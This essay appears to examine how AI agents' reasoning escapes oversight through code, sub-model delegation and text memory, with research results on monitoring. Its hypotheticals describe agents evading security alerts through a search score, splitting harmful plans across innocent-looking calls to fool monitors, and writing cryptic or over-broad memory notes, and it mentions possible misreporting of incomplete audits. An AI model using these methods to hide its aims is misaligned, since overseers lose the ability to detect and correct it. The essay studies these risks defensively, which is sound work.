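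The script also makes some mistakes easier to find. Anthropic's sample code adds up everything the expenses tool returns and compares the total with the travel limit. This is correct only if the tool returns nothing but travel costs, and the tool's short description doesn't specify this. A reader can find the assumption in one line of the script but couldn't detect it from the final names alone. It would probably also be harder to notice in 2,000 lines of written addition.

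### A million steps in four lines

The expense script does a few thousand additions, but an equally short program can do far more arithmetic. One such program starts with 1 and repeatedly squares the number, adds 1, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 1,000,003. The first five results are 2, 5, 26, 677 and 458,330. The division first changes the result at the sixth step: 458,330² + 1 = 210,066,388,901, which leaves a remainder of 758,706.

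Suppose an agent needs the millionth value. Each step takes roughly 20 tokens when written out like the last step above, so the whole calculation would take about 20 million tokens. At 100 tokens a second, the model would be writing for more than two days. A person checking one line every second without a break would need eleven and a half days.

The model would also have to be extraordinarily reliable. To have an even chance of finishing without a slip, it could make no more than about one error in 1.4 million steps. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, found a way to get language models through a task of this length, the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They gave every move to a fresh call of the model, and repeated the call until one answer led every other by *k* votes. If each call is right with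 probability *p* and all the wrong calls agree with each other, the vote settles on a wrong move with this probability:

1 / (1 + (*p* / (1 − *p*))^*k*)

For a model that is right 99 per cent of the time, a lead of three votes gives about a one-in-three chance of completing the puzzle without an error. A lead of four raises that to about 99 per cent but takes more than four million calls. Meyerson and colleagues concede that a program could have solved the puzzle, but they were studying how reliably models can carry out long tasks.

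An agent that can run code would write something like this:

```
x = 1
for step in range(1_000_000):
    x = (x * x + 1) % 1_000_003
print(x)
```

The `%` sign means "keep the remainder after dividing by". The program takes a few dozen tokens to write and well under a second to run, and it prints one number. The program doesn't record the 999,999 earlier values, but as with the pencil program, the reader knows exactly what the computer did and can run it again. For this task, the program is a better record than 20 million tokens of written arithmetic.

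A reader who reruns the program can also learn things the agent may never have noticed. Only 1,000,003 remainders are possible, so the sequence must eventually return to an earlier value and then repeat. With a rule like this one, that usually happens within a few thousand steps. An extra line that prints each value would show where the repetition starts, and the reader could then work out the millionth value without running the remaining steps.

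But the program doesn't show why anyone wanted the number. With a much larger divisor and a search for common factors, the same loop is the core of Pollard's rho method, a standard way to find a number's prime factors. It might be run by a student as an exercise or by an attacker on a weak encryption key. To tell which, an overseer needs the surrounding text, or at least needs to know where the divisor came from.

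### Ten thousand weights in plain view

Suppose an agent has several possible plans and uses a program to choose one. The program describes each plan by 99 numbers, such as its cost and expected duration. It uses 9,900 stored weights to combine these into 100 intermediate values, replaces any negative values with zero, and uses another 100 weights to combine the results into a single score. The program picks the plan with the highest score. An earlier training run set all 10,000 weights by adjusting them until the scores fitted a set of examples.

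The weights are in a file next to the program, so a reader can see every character and run the program again to get the same choice. The reader still can't tell why plan C beat plan B. The thirty-seventh intermediate value might be 0.82 for plan C and 0.47 for plan B, but nobody knows what that value stands for. The reader can change one input at a time, for example by doubling the cost of plan C, and see whether the choice changes. This shows what the choice was sensitive to, but not what general rule the weights follow or how the program would rank a plan unlike the ones tested.

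Scoring a plan is also a very shallow computation. It takes 17 sequential steps by the counting rules of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, while the four-line loop does a million squarings. Long chains of hidden steps therefore don't explain why a program is hard to understand.

Four differences between programs seem to matter more:

- Someone can read the whole specification. The loop has four lines, and although the scoring program may be almost as short, its behaviour depends on 10,000 numbers as well.
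- The reader knows the inputs. The loop starts from 1. To follow the scoring program, a reader would also have to know who or what described each plan by those 99 numbers.
- Running the program again gives the same result. Both examples pass this test, but a program fails it if it uses random numbers without recording them or fetches a web page that has since changed.
- The steps mean something to people. "Add up this person's expenses" does, and the thirty-seventh intermediate value doesn't.

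Repeatability is the easiest of these to arrange, but readers are also most likely to overrate it, because they can confirm a result without understanding it.

How readable the steps are depends partly on how the agent writes its code. Variable names don't affect how an interpreter runs a program, but in 2022 they did affect the model's accuracy. Gao and colleagues found that Codex solved 71.8 per cent of word problems when the example programs used names such as `money_left`, and 59.0 per cent when they used single letters. Adding explanatory comments to the single-letter version raised the score to 69.0 per cent. Developers who wanted accurate answers therefore had a reason to encourage code that people can follow. Stronger models may depend less on such names, which would weaken that reason.

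### Programs as the cause of the answer

Offloading a calculation to code can also ensure that the answer follows from the reasoning. An ordinary chain of thought doesn't guarantee this, because the same network writes both the reasoning and the answer.

*Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) splits question answering into two stages. First, a language model translates the question into a chain of plain-language subquestions and code. Then a deterministic solver, a program that always returns the same output for the same input, runs the code to produce the answer. The solver receives only the code, so any other information, guess or bias in the model can affect the answer only by changing the code it writes.

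In the school pencil example, the program (23 × 17 − 46) ÷ 15 gives 23 pencils per class. If someone changes the 46 to 50, the solver returns 22.73, because it computes its answer only from the program. A language model given a chain of thought with the same change might still answer 23, perhaps because it had already computed that from the question.

The guarantee covers only the second stage. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that the translation from question to code remains opaque. A model could settle on an answer first and then write a program that produces it, in the extreme case the single line `print(23)`. The solver would execute that program just as faithfully, but the code would not explain how the model reached the answer.

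Mistakes can also enter when the model translates a problem into a program or logical formulas. *Logic-LM* (2023), which pairs a language model with logic solvers, guarantees faithful reasoning only if the model has formulated the problem correctly. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that an interpreter runs a program as written even if the program formulates the problem incorrectly, so it doesn't catch such errors. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), a small translation error can badly distort the result, and the translation may omit information needed to solve the problem.

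One remedy is to translate a question more than once and compare the results. *HyperLogic* (2026), a set of hard logic problems in Chinese, used two models to translate each problem independently, then added several layers of auditing and a review by human experts. It still doesn't guarantee every answer, because both models might misread a sentence in the same way. Even this much checking leaves some doubt about puzzles with definite answers, so an overseer should not assume that an agent's code matches its instructions just because it ran without errors.

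Even an error-free translation of a question into code can contain all of the judgement needed to answer it. One worked example in Gao and colleagues' prompts lists a chair, two potatoes, a cauliflower, a lettuce, two tables, a cabbage, two onions and three fridges, and asks how many are vegetables. The example program lists only the vegetables, with their quantities, and adds them up to get 7. A model that follows this pattern on a new question leaves the addition to Python, but it has to choose which items to count before it can write the list.

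Models can also write programs to make decisions that people argue about. *MuSR* (2023), a set of problems written as stories, includes some in which the model has to assign people to two tasks. In one method tested, the model is told to write a program that rates each person's skill at each task and how well each pair works together, then adds up the ratings for every option. Suppose such a program contains the lines `anna_sales = 1` and `ben_sales = 3`. Anyone can follow the addition that sends Ben to the sales job. The program doesn't show why the model gave Anna a 1, and it would look the same if her sex had affected the rating. An overseer would have to look for the reason in the model's chain of thought, where it may not appear, or change details of the story and see whether the ratings change.

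### Specified computation and open-ended judgement

Someone defending the readable-thinking argument could accept all this and still argue that programs don't threaten it, because code can only carry out thinking that someone has already specified. The model would still have to decide what to compute and what to do with the result, so its planning and judgement would stay in the text, and overseers would lose sight only of the arithmetic.

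The reply relies on a distinction between specified computation and open-ended judgement. A computation is specified when its instructions fix the answer, no matter who or what carries them out. Finding the millionth value of the sequence is specified, and so is listing the people who overspent, once the script has defined overspending. Judgement is open-ended when someone still has to decide what would count as a good answer, as when assessing how good Anna is at sales.

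The reply is largely right for ordinary calculation and data handling. Gao and colleagues' 16 unchanged chains of thought show how well planning can be separated from arithmetic. But even in this kind of work, a judgement can go into the code as a bare number, as it does in the Anna program. The reply is weaker for programs whose instructions determine an answer that nobody has thought of.

Search programs routinely produce answers that no person or model considered beforehand. A delivery firm can assign 12 couriers to 12 districts, one each, in 479,001,600 ways. A short program can calculate the cost of each assignment and keep the cheapest, as defined by the programmer. In one sense the reader has a complete explanation of the result, since it costs less than all the others, but nobody has thought about its consequences. If the programmer forgot to include travel time between a courier's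 home and the district, the cheapest assignment may send someone across the city every morning, and neither the code nor the chain of thought contains any decision to do that.

Most of what an overseer needs to know about a search program is in its scoring rule. For example, an agent might search for a series of actions on a company's network and rate each series by *progress* − 5 × *alerts*, where *alerts* counts the security warnings that the actions set off. If the agent worked out the same plan in its chain of thought, it would have to write at length about how to avoid being noticed. In the search program, the second term of the formula replaces several pages of incriminating reasoning. Someone who reads the code and understands what *alerts* means can still see the aim, but if the agent had called the quantity `c7`, the reader would have to trace it through the program to find out what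 it was.

So even if severe harms require long reasoning, that reasoning can take place in a search that nobody reads. An overseer can partly compensate by examining the resulting plan before the agent acts on it. This is easy when the plan is a table of 12 couriers, but much harder when it is a thousand actions on a network, each of which may look harmless.

An agent can also train a model of its own inside the sandbox. Agents could already do this on a small scale in 2024. Wang and colleagues show one, built on the small open model Mistral 7B, that downloads a table of data, fits a regression model and plots the results without any worked examples. A simple regression has one coefficient for each named quantity, so people can usually interpret it. But the software library that the agent used, scikit-learn, also offers small neural networks, and the agent could switch to one by changing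 little more than a name in the script. The script would still be short and legible, even if it produced ten thousand weights of the kind described earlier. The overseer could learn from it which data the agent used and what the training rewarded, but not which rule the trained weights follow.

Measures of hidden reasoning largely leave this case out. Sheffield and colleagues don't count it as extra depth when an AI system changes a model's weights, even its own, through readable code. They make an exception for systems trained to update their own weights many times while producing a single answer. They also advise companies to leave out narrow models when reporting depth, since such models don't do general-purpose reasoning. This makes sense for comparing the designs of large models, but when an overseer investigates one run, the choice that needs explaining may have been made by a narrow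 model that only ranks plans.

Downloaded code raises a different difficulty, because its specification is public but not in front of the reader. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a question about interest rates leads to a cubic equation. The model writes the equation and passes it to SymPy, a free Python library for algebra, in a call of one or two lines. The method of solution is in the library. This hardly matters with SymPy, because many people use it and anyone can check the answer by substituting it into the equation. When a result is easy to check, an overseer doesn't need to read the library, even if the computation is hard to follow.

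Few of the choices an agent makes are that easy to check. If an agent installs an unfamiliar package and calls a function named `rank_suppliers`, the overseer knows only the function's name and its output. The function might contain a formula, a file of learned weights, or a few lines that send the list of suppliers to another language model and return its answer. To find out, someone would have to keep a copy of the exact version, since the author may later replace it, along with any data it fetched while running. They would then have to read the code, and packages can contain more than anyone has time to read. The agent's chain of thought may be of little help, because the agent may not have read the package either.

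## Handing parts of a task to other models

An agent can also hand part of a task to another language model. Unlike a search program, which needs a scoring rule, that model can take a request as loose as "find the weak points in this contract", decide what counts as a weak point, plan the review and report back in a sentence. Planning and judgement that might have appeared in the first model's text may then be missing from it too, so an overseer needs both models' texts and a way to connect them.

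### Recursive Language Models

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, described a general way to do this and extended the work in 2026. They wanted models to handle very long inputs. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and its answers often get worse well before the window is full. For GPT-5, OpenAI's main model in mid-2025, the window was 272,000 tokens. A recursive language model (RLM) works around the limit in six steps:

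1. The harness stores the user's whole prompt as a variable in a Python session.
2. The main model, or root, receives only a short description of the prompt, such as its length and opening words.
3. The root writes code to look at parts of the text and cut it into pieces.
4. The code sends the pieces to other models, usually in a loop, and each call returns an answer.
5. The answers collect in variables. The root sees a shortened version of whatever its code prints, and then writes more code.
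6. When the root marks a variable as the final answer, the harness returns its contents to the user.

The root may never read most of the input or most of the answers. An agent that requests sub-model calls one at a time has to write out every request, which puts a practical limit on how much it delegates. The loop in step 4 removes that limit, because a few lines of code can make thousands of calls. Qwen3-Coder, an open-weight Chinese model, made thousands of calls on basic tasks until Zhang and colleagues added a warning to its instructions.

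With this setup, an overseer can't tell from the length of the root's transcript how much reasoning went into its answer. If each round adds *c* tokens to the root's history and its window holds *K*, the root gets at most *K*/*c* rounds. With GPT-5's window and 2,000 tokens a round, that is 136 rounds. But each round can start any number of calls, so the limit on the root's own text doesn't limit the total reasoning behind its answer.

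### What the sub-model calls contribute

OOLONG-Pairs is the test that most clearly shows what sub-models add. It has 20 queries about a roughly 32,000-token list of questions from numbered users. One query asks for every pair of users who have both asked something whose answer is a number or a place. The list doesn't label the questions, so a model has to judge each one from its meaning. The answer can also be very long, since 200 users would form 19,900 pairs. Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen3-Coder had sub-models label the questions line by line. Without sub-models, it had to search for keywords, which is about the best ordinary code can do to judge a question's meaning.

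Zhang and colleagues also used three other tasks. CodeQA consists of multiple-choice questions about collections of source code. BrowseComp-Plus has 150 questions, and the model has to search 1,000 documents to answer each one. OOLONG's questions depend on nearly every line of a 131,000-token list. The table gives scores as percentages, with the average cost per question in brackets where it was reported. For OOLONG-Pairs, the score is F1, which penalises both wrong pairs and missing ones.

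| Method | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 ($0.13) | 0.0 | 44.0 ($0.14) | 0.1 ($0.16) |
| GPT-5 with repeated summaries | 58.0 ($1.31) | 70.5 ($0.57) | 46.0 ($0.13) | 0.1 ($0.13) |
| CodeAct with sub-model calls | 24.0 ($0.06) | 0.0 | 40.0 ($0.85) | 28.4 ($1.11) |
| OpenCode, input in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Claude Code, input in a file | 62.0 ($1.25) | 84.0 ($2.03) | 48.0 ($0.98) | 6.5 ($2.99) |
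| RLM without sub-model calls | 58.0 ($0.18) | 88.0 ($0.44) | 36.0 ($0.37) | 43.9 ($0.69) |
| RLM with one level of calls | 62.0 ($0.11) | 91.3 ($0.99) | 56.0 ($0.43) | 58.0 ($0.33) |
| RLM with three levels | 58.0 ($0.15) | 92.0 ($0.51) | 58.0 ($0.51) | 76.0 ($0.39) |

OpenCode and Claude Code are coding agents. Claude Code used Claude Opus 4.1, and the systems in the other rows used GPT-5. The RLM's calls went to the smaller GPT-5-mini. With three levels, a called model can run as an RLM and make further calls.

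Most of the gain on CodeQA and BrowseComp-Plus came from keeping the input outside the model's context window, and OpenCode did that slightly better than the RLM. Sub-model calls made a large difference only on the two tasks where a model has to interpret almost every line. Overseers can therefore expect agents to delegate most when a task needs many separate judgements. However, more levels of delegation can lower a score. Qwen3-Coder's score on OOLONG fell from 48 per cent with one level to 26 per cent with two, partly because it often made coding errors, and each further level gave it more chances to make them.

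A model can also delegate reasoning on problems that fit easily in its context window. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on LongCoT-mini, a set of hard problems whose parts depend on one another. It solved 38.7 per cent alone, 50.6 per cent as the root of an RLM, and 65.6 per cent as the root with added advice on dividing up the work. The advice was for the root to do no mathematics, have one sub-model list the steps and their dependencies, and then send each step to a fresh call along with any earlier results it needed. The suggested code required each call to return only a final value, with no derivation. When GPT-5.2 worked alone with similar advice, its score fell to 28.6 per cent.

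A root that follows this advice looks up values, copies them into new questions and checks the answers. Its chain of thought contains almost none of the reasoning that solves the problem. That reasoning is a long series of dependent steps spread over many transcripts, none of which contains them all.

### Orchestrators and sub-agents

Commercial agents now delegate in much the same way. An orchestrator agent assigns work to sub-agents and combines their results. Each sub-agent runs its own agent loop, so it can use tools and change files as well as answer questions. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* recommends them for side tasks that would fill the main conversation with search results or logs, because the sub-agent works in its own context window and returns only a summary. Willison gives the example of a sub-agent that runs a large set of software tests and reports only the failures.

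Splitting up work can also help with problems other than saving space. According to Anthropic's *A harness for every task*, a model working through many rounds tends to lose track of its original goal, especially after summarising its own history, and it tends to favour its own results when it checks them. Separate agents with narrow goals reduce both problems. For example, Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* reports that Claude Code used hundreds of parallel agents to translate the Bun software project from one programming language to another, with two reviewers for each file.

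That translation used a feature that moves orchestration out of the main model's reasoning. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* describes how Claude writes a script that starts the agents, passes results between them and controls what runs next. A run can include up to 1,000 agents. The results stay in the script's variables, and the main model reads only the final answer. Claude Code saves the script, and users can read it before it runs, although in one permission mode the software asks for approval only at the first launch.

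Reading the script can reveal information that the main model never received. In one of Anthropic's examples, a script starts one agent per file to look for missing security checks, then returns the findings. Its last line discards empty results, which occur when an agent fails. If one of 50 agents fails, the main model gets 49 findings and no notice that one is missing. It might then mistakenly report that the audit is complete.

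### One root and fifty calls

Suppose a user gives an agent the public posts of a company's 49 employees and asks it to suggest a date. The root's code sends each person's posts to a sub-model to extract their job and any dates they will be away. The code then puts everyone with a security job into "group B" and makes a fiftieth call with the combined table and the question "On which date are the fewest members of group B at work?" The answer is 15 August.

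This run leaves 51 transcripts, one from the root and one from each call. Together they contain five kinds of material:

| Material | Amount | What a reader can learn |
|---|---|---|
| The root's reasoning | 1 text | How it understood the request, and what it did with the date |
| The root's code | 1 script | How it divided the posts, worded the questions and defined group B |
| Prompts | 50 | What each sub-model had to work with |
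| Chains of thought | 50 | How each sub-model interpreted the posts, and anything else it noticed |
| Answers | 50 | What the root's code received |

A monitor that reads only the root gets the request, the code and the date. It can't check whether the date is right, and one sub-model may have misread a joke about escaping in August as a holiday plan. The monitor can also miss a warning. For example, another sub-model may have written in its reasoning that someone seemed to be gathering information for a break-in, then returned only the job and dates, as prompted. If each call uses 2,000 tokens of reasoning and the root uses 3,000, this monitor reads about 3 per cent of the reasoning.

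A monitor that reads every transcript separately has the opposite problem. It sees 49 routine look-ups and a question about staffing. The fiftieth transcript doesn't identify group B as the security staff, because that definition is in the root's code. The root's transcript is the most suspicious of the 51, but a monitor reading it alone can't see what information came back or how detailed it was.

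Together, the pieces show an agent looking for the day when a company has the fewest guards, but they don't show why. The company's own head of security could have asked for the same date in order to add guards that day. To find out, an overseer needs to know who made the request and what the agent did next, and both are probably in the root's record.

The overseer can also know more about a run than any of the models did. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) distinguishes the complete text of a recursive run from the part the model reads at each step. The root never saw the 50 chains of thought, and no sub-model saw the root's code, but a person with the complete text can read both.

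### When the transcripts are enough

Delegation keeps reasoning readable if the models reason and communicate in text, and if someone keeps every transcript and a record of which call produced which answer. Under Redwood's rule, even thousands of such calls add no opaque serial depth.

Splitting up a task can make it easier to check. Apart from what it learned in training, a sub-model that starts fresh has only the information in its prompt, so a reader can see exactly what it was given. In the example, a reader could change one employee's posts, repeat that call and see whether the answer changes. Lyu and colleagues relied on a similar separation when they gave a solver only the code. If a sub-agent inherits its parent's history, as OpenAI's multi-agent service allows, the reader needs that history as well as the prompt.

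These conditions often don't hold, sometimes because the provider hides the text. In OpenAI's service, which was still in beta in late 2026, a root agent can start sub-agents, which can start more, with no fixed limit on the total. Developers can see the sub-agents' tool calls and ordinary output, when one agent starts another, and the name it gives the task. The instructions and the messages between agents are encrypted, and the service doesn't support reasoning summaries. xAI hides more by default. According to xAI's *Model Capabilities*, users receive only the lead agent's tool calls and final response. The sub-agents' reasoning, tool calls and outputs are encrypted, and xAI includes the encrypted text only on request.

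The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents* reports that since early June 2026 the session history in OpenAI's coding agent has shown an unreadable string in place of the main agent's instructions. This applied to GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra but not to the smallest version, Luna. A bug report asked OpenAI to keep a readable copy on the developer's computer. OpenAI had not given a reason for the change, but The Decoder suggests that it may want to stop competitors from training on the messages, or to avoid storing customers' data in readable form. OpenAI's servers must decrypt the messages before a model can use them, so OpenAI could still monitor them, but its customers can't and would have to trust it to do so.

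Software can also leave text out of logs or displays unintentionally. When an RLM's code calls a model, the function returns only the answer, so the chain of thought is lost unless the harness saves it separately. Claude Code's progress view shows each workflow agent's prompt, recent tool calls and result, but not its reasoning. If an agent stalls, Claude Code restarts it without the earlier attempt's transcript, but any files that attempt changed stay changed. An overseer who reads only the successful attempt's transcript could therefore find file changes that it doesn't explain.

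Sometimes there is no readable reasoning to keep. A bank's agent might send a transaction to a small network trained to detect fraud and get back the number 0.91 with no chain of thought. The ten thousand weights in the plan-scoring program raised the same difficulty, but here the weights may be on another company's servers. A called model could also reason in its internal states, or exchange activations with other models instead of words. Switching models takes very little code. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) describes a set-up in which the function for calling a sub-model has an optional setting that names the model to use. An overseer should therefore record which model answered each call and what it answered.

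### Spreading a plan over innocent-looking calls

The security example assumed that the root's code would reveal the aim, but an agent that wanted to avoid detection could try to divide its plan so that no transcript looked suspicious. GPT-5.2 solved more LongCoT-mini problems when most of its sub-models saw only one step, which suggests that the division itself is feasible. But those problems were harmless and had definite answers, and a real attack would also have to handle unexpected events.

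The evidence about monitoring is more direct. In *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm*, Hu and Wang (2026) designed attacks that spread harm over pieces that each look innocent, and showed that a monitor checking the pieces one by one can miss it. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) also lists, as a risk specific to these systems, that monitoring can't fully observe intermediate states spread across several agents. Neither paper shows that a model would divide a harmful plan this way without being told to.

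An agent that tried to hide a plan by splitting it among other models would have to decide how to divide it and how to put the results back together. By the readable-thinking argument, that work should appear in some chain of thought. This is plausible for an elaborate plan, and it suggests starting with the chains of thought of the root and any sub-model that planned the work. In the LongCoT-mini set-up, for instance, the model that listed the steps received the full problem. But a short instruction to "do this in small, self-contained steps" also produces prompts with little context, and developers give such instructions for ordinary reasons. The root's usual way of working could therefore hide a plan without the root having to reason about how to hide it.

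The obvious remedy is to give one monitor all the transcripts together. This is easy with 51 transcripts, because their 103,000 tokens of reasoning would fit in GPT-5's context window. But 1,000 agents with 2,000 tokens of reasoning each would produce two million tokens, more than seven times what that window holds. The monitor would have to divide the record among sub-models, and if it had each one check whether its piece looked suspicious, it could miss the same harm again. It would probably do better to have them report what information each agent obtained and where the agent sent it, and then judge the combined reports.

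## Notes, files and databases written in text

Agents also have to pass information to their later sessions, because a long task can outgrow the context window and each new session starts with an empty one. Taylor, summarising the UK AI Security Institute's report *Loss of Oversight* (2026), notes that current systems keep their memories in text, which helps overseers, but that future ones might use opaque memory. Overseers can easily open a text file, but it is harder for them to establish whether it explains what the agent does next.

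### Four kinds of text memory

| Kind of memory | What goes in | Who reads it back | What drops out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task notes | The plan, finished steps and confirmed facts | The same agent, later in the task | The rest of the history, once the agent clears it |
| Memory files | Events, techniques and users' preferences | The agent in later sessions | Anything the agent didn't record |
| Context summaries | A short account of the work so far | The same agent, in place of the full history | Most tool results and reasoning |
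| Searchable databases | Many separate entries | The agent, a few entries at a time | Entries that the search ranks too low |

In *Don't Lose the Thread*, Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent two extra tools. The agent uses one to keep task notes, which consist of a list of steps and a list of facts it has confirmed. It uses the other to clear its context whenever it chooses. The software then restarts the model with only its standing instructions, the user's question and the two lists. On GAIA, a set of questions that often require web research, the tools raised Claude Sonnet 4's score from 60.2 to 65.0 per cent. Developers have good reasons to adopt the method, since it also uses only about a sixth or a seventh of the input tokens that an ordinary agent needs.

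Such a reset can also help a reader, because the agent starts from a short, visible text, much as a fresh sub-model does. But a line in the list of confirmed facts doesn't show how the agent confirmed it. To find out, the reader needs the old history, which developers can keep in a log even after the agent has lost it.

Other systems shorten the context automatically, some at fixed intervals and others when the window is nearly full. They either cut old messages or have another model compress them, in which case the agent continues from a summary it didn't write.

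Cloos, Norelli and colleagues studied files that last from one session to the next in *Is this machine playing?* (2026). They gave coding agents a body on a simulated island, with blocks to stack and hills to climb, but no task. Every hour for thirty hours, the software restored the island and cleared the agent's context but kept its files. One file was a log of events, and another held knowledge and techniques. The files grew steadily, and the agents rarely deleted anything from them.

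A file like that can become too long to read in full, so some agents search their memory instead. One example is ReasoningBank, among the four memory systems that Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, tested. After each task, a model writes entries with a title, a one-sentence description and up to five sentences of advice. A separate network converts each entry into a vector, a list of numbers, so that entries on similar subjects get vectors pointing in similar directions. When a new task arrives, the software converts it in the same way and compares it with every entry:

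similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

Here **a** and **b** are the two vectors, and the result is 1 when they point in the same direction. The software pastes the text of the three highest-scoring entries into the agent's input.

The index therefore consists of vectors, but the agent reads only three passages of ordinary text, which an overseer can also read. In opaque memory, by contrast, the model takes in vectors directly.

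The vectors still determine which passages the agent sees. Suppose four entries score 0.83, 0.81, 0.80 and 0.79, the search returns only the top three, and the fourth is a warning that a customer's account is under a legal hold. The agent goes ahead without the warning, and nothing in its input or reasoning shows that the warning existed. To explain the mistake, an overseer needs a record of what the search returned and a copy of the database from that time. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that if an agent stores the same fact in two sessions, correcting one copy doesn't correct the other.

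### The argument from stored beliefs and plans

In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023) made an optimistic case for agents with this kind of memory. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town whose inhabitants are agents. Each agent records what it observes as sentences in its memory. A language model scores the sentences for importance, selects the relevant ones, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the day. The conclusions and the plan go into the same memory.

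In such an agent, sentences function like a person's beliefs, goals and plans. The program around the model gives each sentence its role by inserting it into the prompts the model uses to plan and act. An overseer can therefore learn what the agent is trying to do by reading its memory, and can set a goal by writing one down. A less capable AI system could check the plans automatically and stop any agent whose plan looks dangerous.

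To illustrate how much this might matter, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini start from an estimate by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. It gives the chance that people lose control of artificial general intelligence, with catastrophic results, if someone develops it:

0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.10

The factors are the probabilities that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones, that some systems meet inputs that lead them to seek power, that this power-seeking permanently disempowers humanity, and that this disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. In their bolder illustration, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini divide the first and third factors by ten and halve the second, reducing the total to 0.05 per cent. A more cautious version gives 1.9 per cent. Readable memory mainly affects the third factor, because overseers can disable an agent whose plans they can read. Halving that factor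 alone would give a total of about 5 per cent.

These reductions depend on the stored sentences driving the agent's behavior. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that the network that turns the sentences into a plan is hard to interpret, but reply that people explain one another's actions by beliefs and desires without understanding neurons. Critics doubt that an agent's sentences play the same role as a person's beliefs.

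English words in a file need not have their English meaning. A program could store the opposite of every task and reverse it when reading it back. If the rule is in the code, a reader can use the code to translate the file. Reading the code doesn't help if the network itself has learned to treat a phrase in an unusual way.

Critics also question whether memory would expose a model's secret plan. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that because a model's weights don't change while an agent runs, the model would have to store any long-term plan in the agent's memory, where it "would not be secret". But if similar situations lead the model to the same plan each time, it doesn't have to store the plan, and the memory can consist entirely of ordinary facts. According to the readable-thinking argument, a complicated plan would then have to reappear in the chain of thought of every session, so someone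 who reads both the memory and the chain of thought could still find it. A simple aim, such as favouring one supplier, might not appear in either.

The 2023 paper also assumes that the model doesn't know its answers are steering an agent. This was plausible for a chatbot that received isolated questions, but is much less so now that developers train models to act as agents. Zhu and colleagues, for example, trained one to manage its own notes.

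In a published reply, Yum (2024) raises a different concern, that well-aligned systems are also useful to people who want to cause harm. Kirk-Giannini points out in response that the original argument was about people losing control of AI. Yum's concern could be justified even if every stored sentence meant what it appears to mean.

### What a reader gains and loses

A memory file persists across sessions and is usually much shorter than a single session's chain of thought, which can run to thousands of lines. An overseer can search many agents' files for the same phrase, compare versions to find out when a belief first appeared, or delete a line. On the island, agent 12 never recorded the technique for jumping onto platforms, and in thirty hours it never got onto one. Agent 7 built poor towers, and its file contained the false belief that placing blocks was unreliable and that it should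 throw them into position instead. Finding either fact in thirty hours of transcripts would have taken far longer than finding it in the files.

A file contains only what the agent chose to record, and rewriting the file can lose more information. *Can an LLM dream?* (2026) describes an agent that rewrote its text memory overnight. The agent's score on questions about its history dropped by about 8 points with each rewrite, even when nobody had tampered with the material.

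Agents also tend to leave out the conditions under which a lesson applies. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) had users tell agents to stop asking for confirmation during minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. After one such session, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recorded that the user did "not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". Liang and colleagues describe this as a mismatch between the situations where the original lesson applies and those the note's wording covers. A note is too broad if it covers any situation where the lesson doesn't apply.

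A model rated 599 notes on a five-level scale, from permission for one action on one occasion to general permission for irreversible actions that affect other people. It judged 93 per cent of the notes broader than the user's instruction, by about two levels on average. The notes are in clear English, but a reader can't tell from them that the user was talking about a to-do file.

Researchers could measure such omissions by adapting a test that Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe for chains of thought. They would change one detail of the original session, such as whether the user limited the permission to a single file, and then ask a reader who sees only the note which version the agent encountered. If readers do no better than chance, the note has lost that information. The test would not show whether the agent acts on what the note says.

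Even a complete note may be hard to follow. An agent might write "R2 done, C still off, use J's way" only to save tokens, having defined all three abbreviations earlier in the session. A reader who has only the file can't tell whether "J's way" is a filing method or a way around an access check. In a later session, the same agent may be unable to tell either, and may guess.

An agent can also spread its reasoning over many sessions. In the school pencil example, it could write "391 bought" on Monday, replace it with "345 left" on Tuesday and finish with "23 each" on Wednesday. Each session contains only one step, and by Wednesday the file contains only the answer. An agent could split a longer calculation, or a plan, over forty sessions, as it could over forty sub-model calls. The overseer can reconstruct the reasoning if the software keeps every version of the file and links each entry to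 the session that produced it.

### Deleting, editing and paraphrasing notes

To find out whether a note carries only its plain meaning, researchers can change it and observe the agent:

- If they delete a note that matters, the behaviour that depends on it should weaken or stop, and unrelated behaviour should stay the same.
- If they edit it, the behaviour should change in the way that the new wording would lead a person to expect.
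- If they paraphrase it, the behaviour should not change. If it does, the agent was responding to something in the exact wording.

Each test needs repeated runs with and without the change, because an agent rarely does exactly the same thing twice. Few researchers have published such experiments on agent memory.

Cloos and colleagues selected three of their thirteen experienced agents and erased every mention of one belief or technique from each agent's log and knowledge file. They then compared each edited agent with an intact copy over five one-hour runs on each of four tasks.

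Agent 2 had discovered that throwing a rock hard enough produces new blocks. The island starts with twelve blocks, enough for only two five-block towers. The agent built six towers on average with its memory intact and two without the entries about the rock, while its scores on the other three tasks didn't change. Agent 7 built taller towers without its false belief about placing blocks. Agent 1 had learned to throw blocks in mid-jump, and without the entries about this it took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to land a block on the island's highest point.

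The agents' weights never changed, so these skills must have been stored in the text, and the text's effects largely matched its meaning. But deleting the throwing technique also helped agent 1 get more objects onto the same peak in a different task, which a reader of the file would have been unlikely to predict. The agent apparently did better because it went back to a slower but more reliable method.

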